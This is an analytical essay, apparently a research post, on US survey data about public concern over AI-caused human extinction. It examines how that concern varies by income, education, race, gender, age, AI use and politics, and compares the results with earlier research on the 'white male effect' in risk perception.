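Other columns show a clearer difference. Across the three polls, 18% of the lowest income band were very concerned and 41% were not concerned, compared with 13% and 50% of the highest. Both gaps exceed their margins of error. Poorer people were also more often unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of the lowest band and 44% of the highest were concerned, a gap slightly above its margin of about six points. If "not sure" usually means "not worried", the four-point gap among all respondents is the better measure.

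This pattern doesn't seem to come from poorer respondents more often carelessly clicking the first answer, "very concerned". In the spring 2026 poll, YouGov asked how much people trusted AI with each of four tasks, and the first answer was "a great deal". People with incomes under $50,000 were no more likely to choose it than those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

YouGov's panel may understate the gap, because its poorer members seem more comfortable with technology than poor people in general. In March 2025, 32% of its respondents with incomes under $50,000 said they never used AI tools. A month later, the figure was 42% in the Quinnipiac University Poll, which calls random phone numbers. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two questions differed and YouGov let people say they weren't sure. But if familiarity with AI makes people less worried about it, a more representative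 sample of poor people would probably be more worried than YouGov's.

### Richer people expect more good from AI

Income makes a much bigger difference to opinions of AI in general. In April 2025, Quinnipiac asked 1,562 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, said that lower-income Americans "tend to view AI as a threat" while richer ones see a benefit. The table compares Quinnipiac's results with YouGov's, with the favourable share before the unfavourable.

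| Poll | What it measured | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | AI will do more good / more harm in daily life | 26% / 59% | 36% / 46% | Up to $200,000: 49% / 37%; above: 60% / 30% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | AI's effects on society will be positive / negative | 25% / 41% | 31% / 42% | 42% / 36% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI's effects on society will be positive / negative | 24% / 47% | 34% / 45% | 44% / 37% |

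In Quinnipiac's poll, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more good than harm was 34 points higher among those with incomes above $200,000 than among those in the lowest income band. That gap is too large to be chance. Even if only 100 respondents were in the richest group, the margin of error on the comparison would be about 14 points.

The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life has since risen from 44% in that poll to 53% in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026. But the income gap still appeared in spring 2026, both in YouGov's poll and in a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% of voters in households with $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

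Quinnipiac's 2025 figures don't support the idea that poorer people are more worried about AI because they expect to lose their jobs to it. Among people with jobs, 25% of those in the lowest income band were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, as were 25% of those earning $100,000 to $200,000. Blue-collar workers were slightly less concerned about their jobs than white-collar workers (20% against 25%), yet 54% of them expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, compared with 36% of white-collar workers. They may have been thinking of rising prices, worse service or their children's prospects. These patterns could have changed since, because Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of all workers worried about their own jobs had risen from 21% to 30% by March 2026.

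Richer people are more hopeful about AI than poorer people, but about as scared. In spring 2026, YouGov asked people which words described their feelings about advances in AI. In the highest income band, 34% chose "hopeful" and 22% chose "scared", compared with 19% and 23% in the lowest. This helps explain why a 20-point gap in optimism about AI's effects on society came with only a six-point gap in concern about extinction.

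Still, poorer people tend to be less hopeful about AI and, if anything, more worried about extinction. The pattern was different for race, where Black Americans were less pessimistic than white Americans about AI in general but seemed at least as worried about extinction. Richer and poorer people seem to agree about how capable machines will become. In YouGov's early 2026 poll, 66% of the lowest income band and 67% of the highest thought a technology was at least somewhat likely to become more intelligent than people, or already was.

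### Income, education and class

"Well-off" can refer to income, education or social class, and polls that measure one of them can miss the others. Annual household income rises and falls with age, the number of earners and the local cost of living, while education is usually settled by a person's late twenties. Class is harder to define, but it usually involves some mix of occupation, upbringing, wealth and where people feel they belong. A plumber without a degree may earn four times as much as a doctoral student living on $30,000, and a retired surgeon with a paid-off house and a large portfolio can fall into the same income band as a shop assistant.

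The critics weren't consistent about whether they meant income or wealth. Crawford wrote of "affluent" men, Chowdhury mentioned income but attributed the attitude to wealth, and Lennard was writing about billionaires. The stereotype is also partly about education, since people picture the doomer as a graduate of an elite university, whatever he earns.

Pollsters often report results by education but not by income. The May 2026 tables from CBS News, for example, have no income column, and split only white adults by education. Only paying readers of The Argument can see the full crosstabs of its June extinction poll (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

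YouGov's education results for its two 2026 extinction questions resemble the income results. In the early 2026 poll about "a technology", 41% of both college graduates and non-graduates were concerned. In the spring poll about AI, 43% of graduates and 46% of non-graduates were concerned, a difference well within the margin of error of about eight points.

However, 22% of non-graduates in the spring poll weren't sure, compared with 10% of graduates. Among people with an opinion, 59% of non-graduates and 47% of graduates were concerned, a gap larger than its margin of error of about nine points. Of all respondents, 48% of graduates and 32% of non-graduates said they were not concerned. The spring poll probably exaggerates the difference, because the early 2026 poll found a much smaller one among people with an opinion (48% and 46% concerned).

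Graduates, like high earners, are more hopeful about AI in general. In the spring poll, 42% of graduates expected AI to be good for society, compared with 25% of everyone else. Many people are in both groups, so these tables can't show whether education or income matters more. Class has been studied less than either. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked people about their class, education and household income separately. Its study measured general concern about AI, which none of the three predicted.

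### People who have worked in technology

Critics who say that AI extinction mainly worries well-off white men usually describe those men as technologists too. In an early 2026 YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. About 350 respondents had worked in the industry, so the gap between them and everyone else would have to be about eight points to be clearly more than sampling error.

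The two-point difference also depends on counting people who were undecided. Only about 6% of people with experience in technology weren't sure, compared with 14% of all adults. People with technology experience were more likely than all adults to say they were concerned, but also more likely to say they weren't (51% to 45%). Leaving out the undecided reverses the order, and 46% of people who had worked in technology were concerned, compared with 48% of all adults.

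Seventy-four percent of people who had worked in the technology industry thought a technology would probably become more intelligent than people or already was, compared with 65% of all adults. Yet they were no more worried about extinction than everyone else, which suggests that believing in superintelligence isn't enough to make people fear extinction.

The comparison is a weaker test of concern about extinction from AI because the question was about "a technology". In its spring 2026 poll, YouGov asked about AI by name and also asked whether people had worked in technology, so it has the answers needed for a better test. But its published tables have no column for people who have worked in the industry.

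"The technology industry" is also a broad category, and YouGov didn't define it. In the early 2026 poll, 16% of adults said they had worked in it, two-thirds of them in the past. Besides programmers, they could include someone who packed hard drives decades ago, a receptionist at a software company or a salesman in a phone shop. A programmer who has always worked for a bank might not be included. In the spring poll, 7% of adults said they currently worked in the technology industry, but only 5% said their employer's main business was IT or telecoms.

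The people who had worked in technology were not especially rich, and as a group they were very different from AI researchers. Thirteen percent of people in the lowest income band had worked in technology, compared with 18% in the middle band and 22% in the highest. Because the lowest band has the most people, those who had worked in technology and gave their income were split almost evenly between the three bands. About six in ten were men.

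An older poll gives the critics more support. MarketingProfs reports that in YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. If about 12% of respondents put themselves in that group, as in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, the gap between them and everyone else would just exceed its margin of error. But people who say they know a great deal about AI don't necessarily work on it. The group will have included experts, but also people who had watched a lot of videos about AI. Some may also have learned about AI because they already feared it.

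### The rich people polls don't reach

None of these polls can show what very rich people think, because their highest income bands are too broad. YouGov's starts at a family income of $100,000, which a nurse married to a police officer could easily earn together, and it included between a fifth and a quarter of the people who gave their income. The highest band starts at $150,000 in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) and at $200,000 in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac's top band excludes most of the middle class but still includes many dentists and married engineers.

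Even a higher cut-off wouldn't help much. A perfectly representative sample of 1,000 adults would contain about ten people from the richest 1%, too few to report separately, and would almost never include a billionaire. The very rich may also be harder to recruit, since they have little reason to answer surveys for small rewards. And income bands can miss wealth, because a founder who takes a token salary but owns shares worth billions could truthfully tick "under $50,000".

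Opinions seem to differ within the top income band. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 35% of people with household incomes above $200,000 used AI tools very often, compared with 15% of those on $100,000 to $200,000. The richer group was also 11 points more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life. The poll didn't ask about extinction, so we can't tell whether fear of it also differs between these two groups.

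YouGov's figures could easily hide a large difference between the richest people and the rest of its top income band. Suppose a quarter of that band had incomes above $200,000, and 55% of them were concerned about extinction, compared with 35% of the rest. The published figure for the whole band would be 40%, the same as the middle band's average across the three polls. So the polls are evidence against worry rising steadily with income, but they can't rule out unusual worry among the few very rich people the critics mainly have in mind.

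## Are white men the most worried group, or the least?

None of the polls described so far reports how worried white men, or well-off white men in particular, are about AI extinction. But arithmetic shows that white men can make up at most a little more than a quarter of the people who tell YouGov they are concerned. Research on other dangers suggests that white men, especially richer ones, should be the least worried group. The AI polls weakly suggest the same.

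### What separate columns can hide

In June 2025, YouGov found that 43% of adults were concerned about AI extinction. Suppose that well-off white men are 12% of adults, and that the critics are right and 60% of these men are concerned. If everyone else shares one lower rate, that rate is about 41%. The table shows what a pollster would find if men were 48% of adults, white people 63% and well-off people 30%. The gaps in the table use unrounded figures.

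| Group | Concerned | Concerned among everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off white men | 60% | 41% | 19 points |
| Men | 46% | 41% | 5 points |
| White people | 44% | 41% | 4 points |
| Well-off people | 48% | 41% | 8 points |

Most pollsters publish only the last three rows. In those rows, the 19-point difference shrinks to between four and eight points because each column mixes well-off white men with many other people. In a poll of 1,100 adults, all three gaps could easily be due to chance.

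Pooled polls are a better test, and they count against this version of the charge. In YouGov's three polls from 2025 and 2026, the top income band was about four points less concerned than the bottom one. Within the margin of error, the top band could be about one point more concerned, but not eight. Well-off white men could still be at 60%, but because only about 40% of the whole top band was concerned, the figure for well-off women and non-white men would have to be just 27%. That is possible, but nobody has suggested a reason for it.

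### The closest that polls come

Pollsters sometimes report results for combinations of traits, but not on extinction. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 broke down its AI results by gender, college degree, generation and income, but not by race. Men and people with household incomes above $200,000 were less likely than average to be very concerned about AI in general (32% and 31%, against 38% of all adults). This suggests that rich men are less worried than most people, unless the two traits interact in an unexpected way.

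A May 2026 CBS News poll divided white adults by education. It found that 73% of white graduates expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of other white adults, 60% of Hispanic adults and 54% of Black adults. White graduates were also more likely than other white adults to say that AI companies want to make people's tasks easier (75% to 64%), so they saw more of both the harm and the benefit. But these figures include both men and women, and neither question mentions extinction.

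When a pollster releases each person's answers, researchers can choose which groups to compare. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, releases these data, and its 2024 edition asked about AI. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Banerjee, 2026) used 1,074 of those responses to study who worries that AI will replace workers. Anyone could use the same data to compare well-off white men with everyone else, but only about 130 respondents would be in that group, so the gap would have to reach about 12 points to mean much. The comparison would also measure worry about jobs rather than extinction.

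YouGov probably already has the data to compare well-off white men with everyone else on extinction risk. Its three recent polls together include roughly 530 of these men, enough to detect a gap of about six points. Its April 2023 poll of 20,810 adults should include about 2,500, enough to detect a gap of three points. YouGov would only need to tabulate the existing responses by gender, race, and either income or education together.

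### How much of the worry could be theirs

If half of white graduates are men, white male graduates are about 12% of American adults, which limits how much their views can affect national poll results. White graduates made up 496 of the 2,058 people in the weighted CBS News sample, or 24%. YouGov weights that sample to match Census Bureau surveys on gender, age, race and education.

The answer is similar for income. About a quarter of the people who tell YouGov their income have a family income of $100,000 or more. If white men were 40% of that group, compared with 30% of all adults, then white men with family incomes that high would be about 10% of adults.

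Well-off white men are 12% of the population, and 43% of the population is worried about AI extinction. Even if all well-off white men were worried, they would make up 28% of the worried (12 ÷ 43). At least 72% of the people who are worried must therefore be women, non-white or not well-off.

The real share is almost certainly lower. If well-off white men were twice as likely as everyone else to be concerned, 77% of them would be concerned, but they would make up only 21% of concerned people. If they were just as likely as everyone else to be concerned, they would make up 12%.

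The limit depends heavily on how many people a poll counts as worried:

| Poll and answer | Topline | Most that well-off white men could make up |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026: concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% | 16% |
| YouGov, April 2026: very or somewhat concerned | 45% | 27% |
| YouGov, June 2025: very or somewhat concerned | 43% | 28% |
| Jain for The Argument, June 2026: extinction likely | 27% | 44% |
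| YouGov, April 2023: very concerned | 19% | 63% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023: AI the most likely cause of extinction | 4% | 100% |

A small group can account for most of a worry only if few people share it. A critic who counts only the very concerned could therefore still say that most of them are well-off white men. But almost every such man would have to be very concerned, which is hard to believe when only 13% of people in YouGov's top income band were very concerned in the recent polls.

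The limit also doesn't show which group worries most. There aren't many well-off white men, so they could be the most worried group in the country and still be a small minority of the people who worry.

### The white male effect

Psychologists have studied who fears what for decades, and their best-known finding on race and gender is that white men tend to rate risks lower than other groups do, the opposite of what the critics charge. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) drew on a random telephone survey of 1,512 American adults, who rated the health risk to the public from each of 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, ozone depletion, street drugs and sunbathing. On a scale from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk), white men gave an average rating of 2.8, compared with 3.1 for both white women and non-white men and 3.3 for non-white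 women.

For every hazard on the list, white men were the least likely to call it a high risk. Among non-white people, men and women differed clearly only on stress. This pattern, known as the white male effect, is hard to explain by biology, because whatever makes women more cautious than men should also do so among people who aren't white.

A minority of white men accounted for the gap. Flynn and his colleagues set white men aside, starting with the one who gave the lowest ratings, until the rest had the same average as the women and non-white men in the survey. They had to set aside 246 of 616, or 40%, though later papers usually put the share at about 30%.

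The 246 were also richer and better educated. Thirty-two percent had household incomes above $50,000, a good income in 1993, compared with 21% of the other respondents, and 43% had degrees, compared with 26%. They were more conservative, and 63% trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear power plants, compared with 40% of the others.

The method exaggerates how distinct these men are. Any group with a lower average will contain some low scorers who account for the difference, so finding them doesn't prove that they are a distinct type. The effect for white men as a whole is more robust, since it hardly shrank when the researchers accounted for income, education, politics and age.

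Chowdhury and Flynn's team both start from the idea that white men lead more sheltered lives. Chowdhury thinks this frees them to fear the apocalypse, while Flynn's team suggests that white men may feel safer because they run, and benefit from, so many of the risky activities. The team's list of risks included large, shared dangers, such as climate change and nuclear waste, and white men were less worried about those too.

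### Why some white men see less danger

*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane et al., 2000), a second national survey, found that white men again differed from everyone else in their judgements of risk, their trust and their view of society, although Asian men resembled them on some risks. Another study found that Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks low. Being white may therefore matter less than some other factor that often accompanies it.

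In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005, published in 2007 as *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition*), Kahan, Braman and colleagues proposed that the missing factor is how people think society should work. They argued that people dismiss a claim of danger when it threatens an activity that gives their group its standing. For example, a man who earns respect by running a factory has a motive to doubt that factories poison people.

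The researchers surveyed 1,844 adults by telephone in 2004, including 519 white men, and placed each on two scales. One scale runs from "hierarchists", who accept a society in which rank, sex or office decides who does what, to "egalitarians", who don't. The other runs from "individualists", who expect people to fend for themselves, to "solidarists", who expect them to depend on one another. The table gives average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution, and higher numbers mean more concern.

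| Group | Everyone | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.83 | 2.61 | 3.23 |
| White women | 3.13 | 2.90 | 3.35 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| Black men | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

The white male effect is large in the middle column and nearly gone in the last one, where the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Hierarchical individualists pulled down the average for white men because they made up 49% of that group, compared with 8% of Black men.

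Under the theory, people's worry about a risk depends on whose way of life the warning seems to criticise, so it doesn't predict that white men will be the least worried about every risk. Kahan and his colleagues predicted that women with hierarchical views would be the most inclined to believe that abortion is medically dangerous, because they see easy access to abortion as belittling motherhood. On guns, they expected hierarchical and individualist people to worry more about being left defenceless than about being shot.

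Worldview still leaves much of the variation in environmental concern unexplained. The researchers could account for 21% of it using age, income, politics and other factors, and 27% after adding worldview. Some of their worldview questions, such as whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights, are also close to political questions.

Vulnerability is the main rival explanation. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) surveyed 1,192 people for *Discrimination, vulnerability, and justice in the face of risk* to test whether those who feel vulnerable and unfairly treated see more danger. These feelings partly explained people's risk ratings, but race and gender still predicted the ratings after accounting for them.

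Local studies also support the basic pattern. In "Cancer Alley", the polluted stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* found women more worried than men and Black residents more worried than white ones. Risk-accepting white men again accounted for much of the difference. In Houston, *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk* found that Black residents saw more danger in air pollution than white residents did, even after adjusting for how much pollution they lived with. The gap between Hispanic and white residents disappeared after the same adjustment. The size of such gaps can also vary by country. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* found women more worried than men about radiation from wireless technology in both Greece and Germany, but the difference was greater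 in Greece.

### Does AI extinction fit the pattern?

In Kahan's survey, white men and white women differed by about half a standard deviation in their concern about pollution, a moderate difference, while Black men and women hardly differed. If fear of AI extinction followed the same pattern, the crosstabs would look very different. On a question to which 43% of people answer "concerned", white men and white women would be about 19 points apart. The gap between all men and all women would be smaller, at about 12 points, because Black men and women would hardly differ. Black Americans would be about 20 points more likely than white Americans to answer "concerned".

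In YouGov's polls, concern was one point higher among women than men and three points higher among Black respondents than white ones. Even at the upper end of their margins of error, both gaps are less than half of what older research would predict. White men could be slightly less concerned than other people, but not by as much as in the older research.

The share of people who say they are *not* concerned fits the prediction better. Men were seven points more likely than women to say so, and white respondents were nine points more likely than Black or Hispanic ones. These gaps are about half the predicted size but exceed their margins of error. People in the top income band were also nine points more likely to be unconcerned than those in the bottom one, which matches Flynn's description of the calmest white men as richer than average. If these differences add up, well-off white men are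 the group most likely to be unconcerned. Adding them assumes that race makes the same difference among men as among women. It didn't in the older surveys, where the difference made white men stand out even more than adding would suggest.

In the pooled 2025 and 2026 polls, men were only two points more likely than women to say they were "not at all concerned" (21% to 19%), which could be chance. Men's lower concern came mostly from choosing the milder answer, "not very concerned". This fits badly with the idea that a block of men see almost no danger anywhere, because those men should have chosen "not at all concerned".

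Women's general opinion of AI is clearly more negative than men's, as the white male effect predicts, but Black Americans are less negative than white Americans. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, also found that women trusted AI less than men did, while non-white participants, particularly Black participants, trusted it more than white participants did. Which group is more worried can also depend on the harm. According to earlier surveys summarised in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Black Americans are more concerned than white Americans that AI in health care will increase discrimination.

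### Why extinction might be different

Pollution affects some groups more than others. In Flynn's survey, 45% of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, and the figure was about 20 points higher among non-white respondents. Human extinction would kill everyone, which would help explain the small gaps between groups on AI extinction risk. It can't fully explain them, though, because white men also stood out on ozone depletion, which nobody could escape by moving.

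Novelty alone isn't enough to narrow the racial gap either. Genetically engineered bacteria were a new hazard in 1993, and the racial gap on them was among the largest in the survey. But people could connect them with food, illness and companies they already distrusted, whereas nobody has seen a machine try to end the human race. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that people's view of AI depends on how close they are to it, what they know and how the media present it. If so, opinions about AI extinction risk may rest on films and headlines that reach men and women of every race, and may differ less between these groups than opinions about a nearby chemical plant.

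The source of the warnings may matter more. Warnings about nuclear power mostly came from outside the industry, and the men who dismissed them trusted the industry's engineers. With AI, some of the engineers and chief executives are giving the warnings themselves, so a white man inclined to believe the people who build a technology could worry more about AI than about nuclear power. No poll has tested this, and few people seem to have much of that trust. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University pollsters that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

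Flynn's idea about control suggests the opposite effect. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that respondents tended to think AI designers take the views of men and white adults into account better than those of other groups. If people feel safer with a technology made by and for people like themselves, white men should be less worried about AI. The two effects could partly cancel out.

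Kahan's theory offers another reason, though it may not last. People can only defend their side's way of life against a warning if they know which side the warning is associated with. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI extinction, so the issue had no clear side. Opinions of AI itself have also been unsettled. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that Democrats and Republicans swapped places between late 2024 and August 2026 on whether they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By September 2026, however, YouGov found liberals 17 points more concerned about extinction than conservatives. If warnings about AI start to sound like attacks on business, as warnings about pollution did, the theory predicts that hierarchical and individualist white men will begin to dismiss them, and that the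 gender and race gaps in YouGov's extinction question will widen.

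## Do age, politics or use of AI explain the differences?

Age, use of AI tools and political ideology seem to explain little of the gaps in opinion on AI extinction by gender, race and income, which are a few points at most. Each of the three has divided Americans by 17 points or more at some point since 2023. They could affect the smaller gaps because men and women, or Black and white Americans, differ in age, politics and how much they use AI. But by spring 2026 age made almost no difference to extinction concern, and ideology is too weakly correlated with gender to change the gender gap by more than a point or two.

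### How age can create a racial gap

Hispanic adults in the United States are younger on average than white adults. Suppose that fear of extinction depended on age but not ethnicity, with 60% of under-30s concerned, 45% of people aged 30 to 64 and 30% of those 65 and over. The first and last figures are from YouGov in April 2023. The middle figure and the population shares below are invented.

| | Under 30 | 30–64 | 65 and over | Concerned overall |
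|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned at that age | 60% | 45% | 30% | |
| Share of white adults | 15% | 60% | 25% | 43.5% |
| Share of Hispanic adults | 30% | 60% | 10% | 48% |

Hispanic adults are 4.5 percentage points more likely than white adults to be worried, but this gap disappears among people of the same age. Party can similarly produce a gender gap if worry differs by party, since women are more likely than men to be Democrats.

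A regression can separate the influence of ethnicity from that of age. The researcher writes each person's predicted answer as the sum of a starting value, an amount for being Hispanic and an amount for their age group. A computer then finds the amounts, called coefficients, that make the predictions closest to people's actual answers. If the formula contains only ethnicity, the coefficient for being Hispanic is 4.5 points. When the researcher adds age, it drops to zero. Adding age to the formula is called "adjusting" or "controlling" for age.

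The critics made a claim about who worries, so the unadjusted gaps are still the proper test of it. If well-off white men were the most frightened people in the country, the critics would be right about that even if age explained the whole difference. Adjusted gaps help explain why one group worries more than another.

### The age gap that disappeared

YouGov's much larger poll earlier in April 2023 also found older people less concerned, so the 30-point gap between young and old later that month was not just due to a small sample. Age made about as much difference to concern about climate change, asteroids and aliens as it did to concern about AI. It made no difference for nuclear weapons or world war, so young people were not more worried about every threat.

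Younger people were more concerned about extinction partly because they thought it was more likely. Thirty percent of under-30s thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. But the gap in concern about extinction from any cause was wider (62% and 29%), so older people also seem to have been less troubled by the same level of risk.

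The age gap had gone by spring 2026, when YouGov found that 43% of under-30s and 44% of people aged 65 and over were concerned that AI would end the human race. People aged 45 to 64 were slightly more concerned, at 48%. The margin of error on the difference between the youngest and oldest groups is about 11 points, so the poll could have missed a modest gap, but not one as large as before. Under-30s were already the least concerned group in YouGov's March 2025 poll.

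With the 2026 figures, the invented example above gives 45% for both white and Hispanic adults. Age therefore can't explain why Hispanic respondents were four points more concerned than white respondents that spring.

In 2023, young adults were more afraid than older people of AI killing everyone, but less concerned about AI in general. That year, Pew Research Center found that 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 42% of under-30s. By June 2026, the share had risen to 55% among under-30s and fallen slightly to 59% among people aged 65 and over.

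### People who use AI

In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%).

Age probably accounts for some of that 26-point gap, because young people both used ChatGPT more and worried more. Suppose 40% of frequent users were under 30 and 5% were 65 or over, compared with 10% and 35% of non-users. If concern at each age were the same as in the example, 50% of frequent users and 41% of non-users would be concerned, a difference of 9 points, or about a third of the gap. The rest may exist because some people tried ChatGPT and were alarmed by how capable it was, while others tried it because they were already fascinated by the idea of dangerous machines.

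People who used AI frequently in April 2023 were early adopters, so their views are a poor guide to those of users today. By spring 2026, only 26% of YouGov's respondents said they never used AI tools. The closest later figure, from late 2024 in MarketingProfs, covers knowledge of AI rather than use. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned than average.

People who don't use AI are more pessimistic about AI in general than heavy users are. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. A few months earlier, the figures were 46% and 34%. Most respondents took part both times, and the number of non-users grew from 195 to 253, so some people may have soured on AI and stopped using it. That would widen the gap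 even if using AI made no one more hopeful.

Richer people use AI more than poorer people but are not more worried about extinction. We might expect them to be if frequent users were still much more afraid of it than non-users, as they were in 2023. Either that pattern has faded or something else about being well-off offsets it. Splitting the extinction question by both income and AI use could show which.

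### Liberals moved and conservatives didn't

The trend by politics is the opposite of the trend by age. Liberals have grown much more worried about extinction since 2023, while conservatives' views have hardly changed. YouGov found a 19-point rise among liberals. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, chance could explain a rise of only about 10 points.

Democrats and Republicans have also moved apart on AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in mid-September 53% of Democrats called those risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov found a smaller party gap early in the year when it asked about "a technology" ending the human race. In April 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, Republicans were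 more likely than Democrats to pick AI, largely because so many Democrats picked climate change.

| Date | What the pollster measured | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, YouGov | Concern that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| April 2023, Rethink Priorities | AI the most likely cause of extinction | Democrats 3% | Republicans 6% |
| February–March 2026, YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
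| March–April 2026, YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | Democrats 52% | Republicans 48% |
| September 2026, YouGov | Concern that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
| September 2026, YouGov | AI's risks are very serious (no mention of extinction) | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |

Some of the shift among liberals may have happened before the spring, so the table doesn't necessarily show a sudden break over the summer. The party gap on AI extinction was only four points in spring, well within its margin of error of about 10, but a gap between liberals and conservatives is usually wider than one between the parties because many Democrats call themselves moderates.

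A message test by Engagious (2026), a consultancy, may help explain the difference between liberals and conservatives. It tested arguments for AI safety rules, including one that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were themselves warning of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If that holds more widely, the executives' warnings in September would have reached both groups but persuaded only liberals. However, a single message test is weak evidence.

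Distrust of technology companies may also matter. In the spring 2026 poll, 54% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were very concerned about AI concentrating power in those companies, though the parties hardly differed on extinction at the time. Nobody has shown that the liberals who distrust the companies are the ones who became afraid of extinction.

### Has the shift changed the gaps by gender and race?

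In a spring 2026 poll, 46% of women and 45% of men were concerned about extinction from AI, the same one-point gap as in YouGov's two earlier polls.

We shouldn't expect ideology to have changed the gender gap much since 2023 either. Suppose women are five points more likely than men to be liberal and five points less likely to be conservative, and only ideology affects concern. Based on the 2023 figures, men would then be a fraction of a point more worried than women. Based on the September 2026 figures, women would be almost one point more worried than men. If the difference in ideology were twice as large, the gap would still be under two points. A poll of 1,100 people couldn't detect a shift that small.

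Race and party are much more closely linked. Suppose 60% of Black adults are Democrats, 30% independents and 10% Republicans, while white adults are 30% Democrats, 35% independents and 35% Republicans. At the spring 2026 rates for each party (38% for independents), 47% of Black adults and 46% of white adults would be concerned, a gap of 1.7 points before rounding. YouGov found a gap of two points, so either party or chance could account for nearly all of it.

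The shift among liberals since then may not follow party lines, because Black Democrats are less likely than white Democrats to call themselves liberal. If the newly worried are mostly white liberals, white Americans could become as worried as Black Americans, or more so. That would make the critics' description a little more accurate on race than it was in 2023. YouGov would have to compare white and Black liberals over time to find out.

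### What the regressions found

Two studies have published regressions on worry about AI with enough detail to check, and both measured general AI concern.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey of 403 Americans. Respondents rated 16 possible concerns, from deepfakes and lost jobs to armed drones and superintelligence, on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned), and the researchers averaged each person's ratings. None of the concerns was closer to extinction than superintelligence, but the survey defined that only as AI that outperforms people at essentially everything, which someone could dislike for many reasons besides extinction.

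Averaging the items is reasonable because people who worried about one tended to worry about the rest. A single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers, but it might not explain much of the variation in fear of extinction.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* is based on a May 2024 survey of 1,330 adults from an opt-in panel. Its measure of concern averages eight ratings, each from 1 to 7, of possible outcomes. These include a robot recommending cancer treatment, fake photographs influencing an election and robots becoming conscious, but again not extinction.

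| | Travis M. | *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* |
|---|---|---|
| People in the regression | 403 | 1,189 |
| Outcome | Average of 16 concerns, 0–4 | Average of 8 concerns, 1–7 |
| Being a woman | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| Income | No clear effect | +0.04 per step up the income scale |
| Being white | Not included | −0.06, no clear effect |
| Politics | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Religion | Spirituality +0.12 | Religiosity +0.08 per step |
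| Experience of AI | Knowledge: no clear effect | Use of AI tools: −0.26 |

Women were more concerned than men in both studies, even compared with men of similar income, education and politics. The difference is small, about a quarter of a point on each scale. In Clearer Thinking's survey, all the traits together, including age and social class, accounted for only 8% of the variation in concern, so they predict very little about how worried a given person is.

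In a survey of 403 people, "no clear effect" does not rule out an effect. Judging by the figures for women, a difference between two groups of similar size would have to be almost 0.2 points to be detected. The model also included three measures of political leaning, along with income, education and class. These traits overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, so each can look unimportant even if together they matter. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not become politicised, but added "Yet".

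Religion deserves more attention. In the 2024 survey, the most religious people scored almost half a point higher than the least religious after adjustment, a larger difference than that between women and men. If religious people are also more afraid of extinction, religion could help explain why more Black than white respondents tell YouGov they are very concerned, but neither study tested that.

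The coefficient for being white is close to zero, but it compares white people with everyone else combined, which can hide a difference confined to one group. In Pew's data, for instance, Asian adults stood out as optimistic even after adjustment for age, income and education.

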